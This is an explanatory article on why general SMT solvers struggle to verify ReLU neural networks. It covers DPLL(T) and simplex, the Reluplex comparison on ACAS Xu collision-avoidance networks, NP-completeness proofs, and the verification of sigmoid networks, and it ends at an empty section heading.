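# Why standard SMT solvers cannot verify neural networks directly, and the specialised verifiers built for them

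## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what does an SMT solver do?

Verifying a neural network means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set on which it fails. The first attempts, in the early 2000s, came mostly from avionics. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the later surge of interest to the discovery that minimal changes to a correctly classified input can make even a very good network respond wrongly. Much of the early work used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true. SMT solvers are usually used to verify software, and their formulas can represent many neural networks exactly. In practice, however, the solvers can handle only very small networks, so researchers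 have since built specialised verifiers.

### Networks as functions

A feed-forward network consists of layers of nodes. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed activation function to every result. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier treats them as constants. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced a solver of that name for ReLU networks, write the values of layer i as

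Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where V₁ is the input, Wᵢ the weight matrix and Bᵢ the bias vector. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. The whole network is then a function f from m real numbers to n real numbers, an alternation of linear maps and max(0, x).

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing that choice in advance.

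A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

When x is below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only ReLU(x) is active, so y = x. Above 0.5, both are active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The graph is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level. Suppose the designer claims that y is at most 0.6. The graph shows that the claim holds, since the maximum is 0.5, but a verifier has to reach the same conclusion from the weights alone. Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their inputs can take either sign within the allowed range. The first input, x, runs from −1 to 1, and the second, x − 0.5, runs from −1.5 to 0.5.

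### Properties and queries

A property pairs a precondition P on the inputs with a postcondition Q on the outputs. In the formulation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the verification problem is to decide whether

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

In the ramp example, P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is y ≤ 0.6. Verification algorithms search for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)) is true. This search problem is the query. For the ramp, the query is whether some x in [−1, 1] gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) > 0.6.

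A query has two definite answers. Sat (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is false. Unsat (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, so it is the desired result even though the name can suggest failure.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proven when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. Katz and colleagues follow the logicians' usage, in which soundness also requires sat answers to be correct. A wrong sat answer is easier to detect than a wrong unsat answer, because a sat answer normally comes with the offending input, which anyone can run through the network to see whether the output breaks the property. An unsat answer is a claim about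 infinitely many inputs, so it can't be confirmed by checking a single one.

For the same reason, testing cannot replace verification. A test can show that a query is sat by finding a counterexample, but no number of passed tests can prove it unsat, because infinitely many values of a continuous input lie between any two tested ones. Evaluating the ramp at a million points leaves nearly all of the interval untested. A regular grid also leaves gaps, so a proof that relies on one holds only if the grid points correctly represent everything between them.

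### Local robustness

The discovery about small input changes gave the field its most common property. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network assigns the same label to x′ as to x.

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. Bounding it by δ lets each pixel of an image vary independently by up to δ, so the precondition is a box around x, with one interval for each coordinate. If the network classifies x as class c by giving c the highest score, the negated postcondition is that some other class scores at least as high as c somewhere in the box. With ten classes, a verifier can check each of the nine other classes in a separate query.

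Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness differently, as a limit on how far the output vector may move when the input moves a little. The two conditions differ because the scores may shift a great deal without changing the predicted class, while near the boundary between two classes a tiny shift can change it. From here on, local robustness refers to the version that requires the label to stay the same.

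This guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen point. It does not imply that the label is correct, since a network that gives every input in the box the same wrong label is still robust there. Katz and colleagues expect robustness to vary from one input to another, so an acceptable δ would have to be chosen for each point.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses another kind of property, based on what the network is for. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that turns sensor measurements into advice on horizontal manoeuvres. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified consists of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

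The full system has seven inputs. The developers limited two of them to discrete values: nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five for the previous advisory. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the five remaining inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the class with the highest.

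Safety Property 3 requires that the network not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Formally, the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Under these conditions, the score for clear of conflict must not be the lowest of the five. The solver checks the negation of this property by searching for an input in this region at which clear of conflict scores no higher than any of the other four advisories.

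Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judge such testing insufficient for the networks, because it cannot rule out faulty behaviour on inputs between those tested.

### How an SMT solver works

An SMT solver checks whether any assignment of values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula combines basic statements called atoms, such as x + y ≤ 2, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A theory defines what the symbols inside the atoms mean. The relevant theory for ReLU networks is linear real arithmetic, in which variables stand for real numbers. A formula in this theory can add variables, multiply them by constants and compare the results, but it cannot multiply two variables together.

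A solver could rewrite the formula as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of atoms, and check them one at a time, but Barrett and Tinelli call this impractical in their survey chapter *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* because the list often grows exponentially. The standard design, DPLL(T), generates alternatives only as it needs them. It combines a Boolean search engine, which chooses alternatives without interpreting the arithmetic in them, with a theory solver, which does interpret the arithmetic but can only check conjunctions.

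The search engine works on the Boolean skeleton of the formula, in which a true-or-false variable replaces each atom. It uses three operations from the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland (DPLL) procedure. It decides by guessing a value for a variable, then propagates by working out what the guess forces. For example, if p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r has to be true, and p is false and r is true, then q must be false. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, it backtracks and tries another value. Modern engines also trace the forced values back to the cause of the contradiction and add a conflict clause, a new condition that stops the search from repeating the same combination of guesses.

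De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, show the two parts working together on the formula

¬(a ≥ 3) ∧ (a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5).

1. The solver replaces a ≥ 3 with p₁ and a ≥ 5 with p₂, which leaves the skeleton ¬p₁ ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₂).
2. The Boolean engine finds a solution: p₁ false, p₂ true.
3. The theory solver translates this back into arithmetic, as a < 3 and a ≥ 5, and finds that no number satisfies both.
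4. It returns the reason as a clause, p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, which expresses the fact that a number of at least 5 is also at least 3.
5. The Boolean engine adds the clause, searches again and finds no solution. The answer is unsat.

If the theory solver had found suitable numbers in the third step, the loop would have stopped there and returned sat. Leofante and colleagues give the example x ≥ y ∧ (y > 0 ∨ x > 0) ∧ y ≤ 0. The Boolean engine makes y > 0 false and x > 0 true, and x = 1, y = 0 satisfies the resulting inequalities. The loop always ends because a formula has finitely many atoms, and these can form only finitely many different clauses. Practical solvers consult the theory solver on partial Boolean solutions during the search, rather than waiting for a complete one, so they can abandon a branch that cannot succeed early on.

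### Simplex

The theory solver for linear real arithmetic receives a set of linear constraints and checks whether they can all hold at once, usually with a version of simplex, the classic linear programming algorithm. Ordinary linear programming finds the best solution, whereas an SMT solver only needs to determine whether a solution exists. Dutertre and de Moura (2006) designed a version of simplex for this purpose in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (2013), it became the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, Yices, MathSAT and CVC4.

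The solver begins by separating equations from bounds. In place of x + y ≤ 2 it introduces a new variable s, with the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≤ 2. The equations then stay the same throughout the run, and only the bounds change as the Boolean engine adds and withdraws atoms. At each moment the solver holds a current value for every variable, and a table of equations that expresses some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others (the nonbasic ones). The current values always satisfy the equations, and the nonbasic variables always stay within their bounds. Only a basic variable can be out of bounds, and the solver repairs it with two operations:

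- An update changes the value of a nonbasic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- A pivot makes a basic variable nonbasic and a nonbasic one basic, by solving an equation for the other variable and substituting the result into the remaining equations. The solver can then update the offending variable directly.

Dutertre and de Moura work through a small example with the equations s₁ = −x + y and s₂ = x + y, in which every variable starts at 0.

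| New bound | What the solver does | x | y | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −4 | updates x | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| x ≥ −8 | nothing, as the bound already holds | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| s₁ ≤ 1 | pivots s₁ with y, then updates s₁ | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
| s₂ ≥ −3 | finds a conflict | | | | |

After the pivot, the equations are y = x + s₁ and s₂ = 2x + s₁. To satisfy s₂ ≥ −3, s₂ must rise from −7 to −3, but it can rise only if x or s₁ does, and both are already at their upper limits. The constraints therefore contradict one another. The equation for s₂ shows that the conflict comes from x ≤ −4, s₁ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ −3, so the solver gives the Boolean engine a conflict clause stating that at least one of them must be false. The clause omits x ≥ −8 because that bound did not contribute to the conflict. Shorter clauses speed up the search by ruling out more combinations, and Dutertre and de Moura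 report dramatic improvements from keeping explanations minimal.

Backtracking is fast because the solver only restores old bounds and leaves the equations unchanged. A fixed rule for choosing which variables to pivot guarantees that each check terminates. The solver treats a strict inequality such as y > 0.6 as y ≥ 0.6 + δ, where δ is a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number. With an hour allowed for each of 1,343 benchmark problems, the new solver failed on 62, while the version of Yices from the previous year's competition failed on 229.

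### The ramp example as a formula

To give the ramp query to such a solver, one writes a for the output of ReLU(x) and b for the output of ReLU(x − 0.5), and spells out the two states of each ReLU:

−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1
∧ ((x ≥ 0 ∧ a = x) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ a = 0))
∧ ((x ≥ 0.5 ∧ b = x − 0.5) ∨ (x < 0.5 ∧ b = 0))
∧ y = a − b ∧ y > 0.6

Every atom is linear, so the formula is in linear real arithmetic. The correct answer is unsat. Simplex can handle everything here except the two occurrences of "or" between the states of a ReLU. The Boolean engine has to pick a state for each ReLU before simplex can check the resulting linear constraints.

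## Why do standard SMT solvers fail on networks they can express?

Linear real arithmetic with "or" describes every ReLU network exactly, in a formula that grows only in proportion to the network. The common explanation that SMT solvers fail because their logic cannot describe a neural network is therefore wrong for ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows how to translate questions about ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic and back. Both translations take polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at most as a fixed power of the question's size. Max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of several inputs, also fit, because "the output equals one of the inputs and is at least as large as all of them" is a combination of linear statements. The difficulty begins when the solver has to search the formula.

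### From two ReLUs to 2ⁿ cases

In the ramp query, the solver checks whether y can exceed 0.6. The formula has one "or" for each of the two ReLUs, and each "or" has two sides, so there are four cases.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Values of x | y | Can y exceed 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0 | no |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x < 0.5 | x | no |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | no |
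| inactive | active | none | none | no |

No case allows y > 0.6, so the answer is unsat. The last case is impossible regardless of the output, because x cannot be both below 0 and at least 0.5. But in the basic DPLL(T) loop, the Boolean engine treats x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5 as unrelated until simplex finds the contradiction.

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that the Boolean engine may consider all of them and call simplex separately for each. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion cases per second, checking them all would take more than 10⁷³ years.

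The number of combinations of ReLU states that can occur is often far smaller than the total. Only unstable ReLUs have two possible states, and many combinations of those states are contradictory. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, for instance, each ReLU switches state at no more than one input value. Twenty such ReLUs divide the input range into at most 21 intervals, so at most 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations are possible. But a general solver can rule out the impossible combinations only by finding contradictions, and its running time depends on how many combinations each contradiction eliminates.

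### The experiments of 2010 to 2017

Standard SMT solvers can easily handle very small networks. *Stupid Z3Py Tricks Strikes Back*, a programming tutorial, uses Z3 to verify a toy network with a single input. It describes the example as easy for Z3 but expresses doubt that the method would scale to realistic networks.

Leofante and colleagues credit Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with the first algorithmic verification of a neural network, in 2010. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) describes their case study, in which a network predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the predicted position always stayed within safe bounds. The neurons used sigmoid activations, smooth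 S-shaped curves that linear arithmetic cannot express, so they replaced the network with a simpler approximation that covered all of its behaviour and checked the approximation with an existing solver, HySAT. If HySAT found a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, their program refined the approximation and checked again.

Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then extensively evaluated the SMT solvers of the time. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), their networks had up to 20 hidden neurons, and Yices was the best candidate. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, mentions a 2015 attempt to verify a controller for an inverted pendulum, in which researchers extended the solver iSAT3 but still found networks with 26 nodes challenging. These sizes do not show how well SMT solvers handle ReLUs,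 because the networks had non-linear activations, which add their own difficulty.

Katz and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2017. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each asking whether one output could reach a given constant. All eight were satisfiable. They encoded each ReLU for the SMT solvers as an if-then-else expression (if x ≥ 0 then y = x, otherwise y = 0), which is equivalent to the ramp's disjunction. They also tested Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that handles linear constraints and whole-number variables. Every program had four hours for each query.

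| Program | Queries solved | Times for the solved queries, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1, 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |

Reluplex, which adds ReLUs to the theory solver itself, needed 137 seconds for all eight. The gap is large, but the comparison used only eight queries and two networks, chosen by the team that built Reluplex. The queries were also simple. Each put a single inequality on a single output, and all were satisfiable, so a solver could stop at the first solution it found instead of excluding every case, as an unsat answer requires. Running the network on sampled inputs might have settled some of them. This makes the SMT solvers' failure more striking, but the comparison did not cover proofs that a property holds, which are the main purpose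 of verification.

These figures describe the solvers of 2017. A brief search found no rerun of the comparison with 2024–2026 versions of Z3, Yices or cvc5 (the successor to CVC4), so it is unclear how far newer versions have narrowed the gap.

### Is the problem itself too hard?

One possible explanation is that the problem is NP-complete, so no program could do well on it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

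Verifying a ReLU network with rational weights means deciding whether any input that satisfies one conjunction of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. Katz and colleagues published a proof that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof, so the result still holds.

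Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate to show that the problem is in NP. However, inputs are real numbers, and the proof doesn't show that there is always a satisfying input short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the states of the ReLUs, with one bit for each. Once every state is fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The exponential running time therefore comes only from the ReLUs, and verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs or layers they have.

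The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The proof turns any such formula into a network with one input for each variable, in which 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It builds the network from small components called gadgets:

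- The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.
- The disjunction gadget handles one clause. It adds the three literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). If all three are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and the result is exactly 1, even when two or three literals are true.
- The conjunction gadget adds the results of all the clauses. With m clauses, the output constraint is that this total equals m, which requires every clause to contribute 1.

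Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with the formula

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃).

If X₁ and X₂ are 1 and the other variables are 0, the literal sums are 2, 2 and 1, so all three clauses output 1 and the total is 3, as required. If every variable is 0, the first sum is 0, so the first clause outputs 0 and the total is only 2.

These gadgets work only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network accepts any real number. The contradictory formula (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X) shows the danger. At x = ½, both sums are 1.5, so both clauses output 1 and the total is 2, as if the formula were satisfiable. The construction therefore needs a fourth gadget to exclude intermediate values. Katz and colleagues restricted x to [0, 1], chose a very small number ε, and required

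max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε, which they believed would force x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the requirement excludes nothing. The expression equals ε at x = 0 and x = 1, falls to zero between them, and never leaves the range from 0 to ε, so x = ½ still passes. Their replacement is

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, with the constraint z = 0.

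The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½. The constraint makes that distance exactly ½, so x must be 0 or 1. With this gadget on every input, the network has a satisfying input exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution. The network needs two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause, so building it takes polynomial time. A fast general method for verifying ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

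Making the networks simpler does not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange prove that it persists with a single hidden layer and a single output. In that version, the output for a formula with n variables is

y = (sum of the distances between each xᵢ and ½) − (sum of max(0, 1 − the clause's literals) over all clauses),

with every input in [0, 1] and the constraint y = n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second subtracts something unless every clause is satisfied. They also show that the weights and biases need only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks made only of ReLUs in which no node has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for narrow networks by packing all the variables of a 3-SAT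 formula into one number, whose digits in base 4 are 1 for true and 3 for false. The task of confirming that a property holds has a matching result. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness problems for ReLU networks are co-NP-complete, which is the equivalent of NP-completeness for problems where a "no" answer has the short certificate, in this case a counterexample.

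NP-completeness does not explain why Reluplex answered all eight queries in the 2017 results and Z3 answered none. It applies to the problem, so it limits both solvers equally, and according to the textbook, Reluplex may also need exponentially many splits in the worst case. NP-completeness also doesn't determine how hard typical instances are. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. The Boolean engine inside every SMT solver also solves an NP-complete problem, and engineers use such programs routinely.

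The ACAS Xu networks were far from the worst case. Reluplex proved Safety Property 3, the head-on encounter, on all 42 of the networks it examined, using 52,080 splits in total, an average of 1,240 per network. Its deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22, in networks with 300 ReLUs. As *Proving that safety critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) notes, 2²² is not tiny, but it is far smaller than 2³⁰⁰. The general solvers must therefore have been missing something that makes such queries tractable.

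### Treating a ReLU as an ordinary "or"

Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers failed because they lacked direct support for ReLUs and used exact arithmetic. Reluplex differed from them in both respects, so the comparison alone cannot show how much each one mattered, but other evidence helps to separate their effects.

The Boolean engine handles a ReLU like any other disjunction, in which either p and q are true, or p is false and r is true. It has no information that these atoms describe max(0, x), so it cannot use facts that hold in both states, such as that the output of a ReLU is never negative and never smaller than the input. In the ramp example, where a and b are the outputs of the first and second ReLU, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 are therefore true whether or not the second ReLU is active, but the formula does not include either inequality. Until the engine chooses a state for that ReLU,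 simplex can give b any value, even −10, which would make y large.

Adding the two inequalities halves the work:

1. If ReLU(x) is inactive, then a = 0 and y = −b. Since b ≥ 0, y is at most 0.
2. If ReLU(x) is active, then a = x and y = x − b. Since b ≥ x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5.

Both results contradict y > 0.6, so the solver needs only two cases and never has to fix the second ReLU's state. The two inequalities are a simple relaxation, a set of linear constraints that allows every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, plus some pairs that it can't produce.

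Ehlers tried this idea on full networks by adding a linear relaxation of the whole network to the formula, which shortened the SMT solver's computation times. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the cause, because the solver and its arithmetic stayed the same and only the information about the network changed. It does not show that better formulas are enough by themselves, since Ehlers then built a customised solver around the relaxation and reports much shorter times for the combination.

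General solvers also make little use of ranges for the neurons' values. If a solver can prove that a ReLU's input is always positive in the current case, the ReLU must be active and the solver doesn't need to split on it. General solvers can derive such ranges, but Katz and colleagues note that they do so sparingly because the calculation takes time. It is worthwhile for networks, since in the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often led to ranges that fixed the states of all the others.

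*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), an early commentary, argues for designing theory solvers for a specific domain instead of using SMT solvers as black boxes. Another early commentary, *Proving that safety critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, agrees and suggests that the habit of using existing solvers unchanged was one reason for the field's slow progress.

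### Conflicts that rule out too little

SMT solvers can handle huge numbers of cases in other fields because one conflict can eliminate many cases at once. If a conflict depends on the states of k ReLUs out of n, the resulting clause removes all 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations that share those k states. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a conflict that involves 10 of them removes about one case in a thousand, while a conflict that involves all 300 removes a single case.

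In the original ramp formula, each learned clause removes only one combination of ReLU states, so the solver has to refute all four separately and clause learning saves no work. When both ReLUs are inactive, the contradiction with y > 0.6 needs both a = 0 and b = 0, because if either is missing, the free variable can take a value that makes y large enough. The other three contradictions also depend on both ReLUs. With b ≥ 0 in the formula, the conflict for an inactive ReLU(x) no longer depends on the second ReLU's state, so its clause removes two combinations.

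A fully connected network is likely to produce long conflict explanations because an output can depend on nearly every ReLU, and without a relaxation, each ReLU not yet fixed as active or inactive leaves a free variable. Pruning is therefore poor partly because the solver treats ReLUs as ordinary disjunctions.

The evidence that weak conflicts contribute to the failure is less direct than the evidence for the missing relaxation. Ehlers observes that SMT solvers have to go through many combinations of states before reaching an answer, as weak conflicts would cause them to do. His own solver also searches for a small set of constraints that contradict one another before it learns a clause, which makes sense only if explanations are otherwise too long. But Katz and colleagues report solving times for the SMT solvers, not the length of the learned clauses, so the amount each conflict pruned has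 not been measured.

### The cost of exact arithmetic

SMT solvers usually store numbers as exact fractions, so that rounding cannot make a wrong answer look proven. Ordinary numerical software uses floating-point numbers, rounding each result to fit a fixed length. Katz and colleagues say exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point.

Neural networks can make these fractions very long. Trained weights are arbitrary-looking decimals, and the output of a network with six hidden layers contains products of seven weights. If each weight has six decimal places, an exact product can have 42, whereas a standard double-precision number keeps about 16 significant digits. Pivoting makes the growth worse because every pivot divides and recombines the coefficients, and Katz and colleagues note that a query on a large network can require millions of pivots. The equations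 are also dense. A fully connected network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs has 13,000 weights, each of which is a coefficient in the solver's table.

Even so, exact arithmetic cannot be the main reason for the failures. A tenfold slowdown adds about as much time as three extra ReLUs that the solver has to split, since 2³ is 8. In the 2017 results, Gurobi ran out of time on five of the eight queries even though it calculates in floating point. According to its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise. The difference between two general SMT solvers can also far exceed the tenfold slowdown. Yices and MathSAT solved the same two queries, but on the first query Yices took 1 second and MathSAT took 2,040.

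The encoding may have handicapped Gurobi, which makes it an imperfect control. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable for each of its two states, and used a very large constant M to switch off the constraints of the unused state. To decide where to split, Gurobi first solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which these variables can also take fractional values. If both equal ½, every constraint that links the ReLU's input to its output has a margin of M/2, which leaves the two almost unconnected. The relaxation then gives hardly any guidance, unless Gurobi finds a smaller constant by itself. Without that guidance, its timeouts would be another case of a solver failing for lack of a useful relaxation.

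Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and its developers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic is slow, but without it an unsat answer may be wrong.

### Layers and graphics processors

General solvers also receive a network as one flat collection of equations, with no record of its layers. A program that keeps the layers separate can calculate ranges for a whole layer with a few matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of those multiplications at once. Simplex is harder to speed up in this way because each pivot starts from the table that the previous one produced. Leofante and colleagues argued in 2018 that verification tools should exploit the layered structure and the way convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in an image. They also wanted verifiers to run on the hardware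 that trains the networks, and thought general-purpose reasoning tools were unlikely to be able to verify modern deep networks.

These features cannot explain the gap in 2017, since Reluplex did not depend on them either. It uses GLPK, an ordinary open-source linear programming solver that does not use GPUs, and like the general SMT solvers it works on a table of equations without treating layers specially. Support for ReLUs and floating-point arithmetic was enough for it to solve queries on 300 ReLUs that no general SMT solver in the comparison could solve.

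## What if the network is not piecewise linear, or computes in low precision?

The ReLU queries that Z3 and CVC4 failed to solve had an exact translation into linear real arithmetic, so the only obstacle was solving time. Many networks have no such translation. Smooth activation functions use exponentials, which linear arithmetic cannot express. Every network run on a digital computer also rounds its results, whereas real arithmetic does not. In both cases, a formula in linear real arithmetic describes a different function from the one the network computes.

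SMT solvers have other theories that fit these networks better, but each has a cost.

| Network | Matching theory | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and max-pooling, exact arithmetic | linear real arithmetic | speed, because of the case splits |
| sigmoid, tanh or softmax, exact arithmetic | non-linear real arithmetic with exponentials | any known guarantee of a definite answer |
| any activation, floating-point numbers | floating-point arithmetic | scale, and the answer covers only one order of operations |
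| quantised (small integers) | bit-vectors or fixed-point numbers | the use of linear programming |
| binarised (one-bit values) | Boolean logic alone | generality, since few networks in practice are binarised |

### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(xᵢ) by the sum of them all. At the very end of a classifier, softmax never changes which score is highest, so a local robustness query can leave it out. Anywhere else, the exponentials have to go into the formula. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, replace y = σ(x) with

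(exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x),

which contains an exponential and a product of two variables. Linear arithmetic allows neither.

The product alone would not make verification undecidable. The theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every statement in it in finitely many steps. Whether the theory remains decidable once exponentials are added has been an open question since the 1950s, known as Tarski's exponential function problem. If the theory with exponentials is decidable, so is verifying sigmoid and tanh networks, because the translation above turns every query into a statement of that theory.

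Isac and colleagues also prove the converse for networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common function defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). A verifier that always gave a correct answer for such networks would solve Tarski's problem. The proof builds multiplication and exponentials out of activation functions, starting with the natural logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
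= [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
= ln x.

Logarithms then reduce multiplication to addition, since c = a · b means ln c = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. But a verification query can only express that some input exists, while Tarski's problem also covers statements with "for all". Isac and colleagues close this gap with an earlier result about a restricted exponential, exp(1/(1 + x²)).

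The converse depends on NLReLU, a dependence Isac and colleagues hope to remove. It is therefore unknown whether a complete algorithm exists for networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, or whether finding one would be as hard as Tarski's problem. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters.

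### Answers up to a chosen error

One way to avoid the open problem is to accept a small error. *Verisig* shows that sigmoid networks are δ-decidable, which means the question becomes decidable if every constraint is loosened by a chosen amount δ. The SMT solver dReal works on this principle. Its unsat answers are exact, but it returns δ-sat instead of sat, which guarantees only that the loosened formula has a solution.

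The ramp example has no exponentials, but it shows the effect. With δ = 0.01, the query y > 0.6 remains unsat after loosening, so the solver can still prove that y is at most 0.6. If the designer had instead claimed that y is at most 0.5, which is also true, the loosened query would have a solution, and the solver could return δ-sat even though the property holds. A smaller δ would not help, because the output reaches 0.5 exactly.

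Allowing an error also makes the problem easier in theory. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that deciding whether a network's output can reach a threshold, up to an error ε, is NP-complete for activations such as ReLU and sigmoid, the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks. They extend the result to any property built from linear inequalities by adding neurons that compute the property. For example, "y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0" becomes the single number −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂), which is 0 if both inequalities hold and negative otherwise. The error then applies only to the final number, whereas dReal loosens every constraint. Isac and colleagues leave the relation between the two kinds of approximation to future work.

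### Tests on motor-sensor networks

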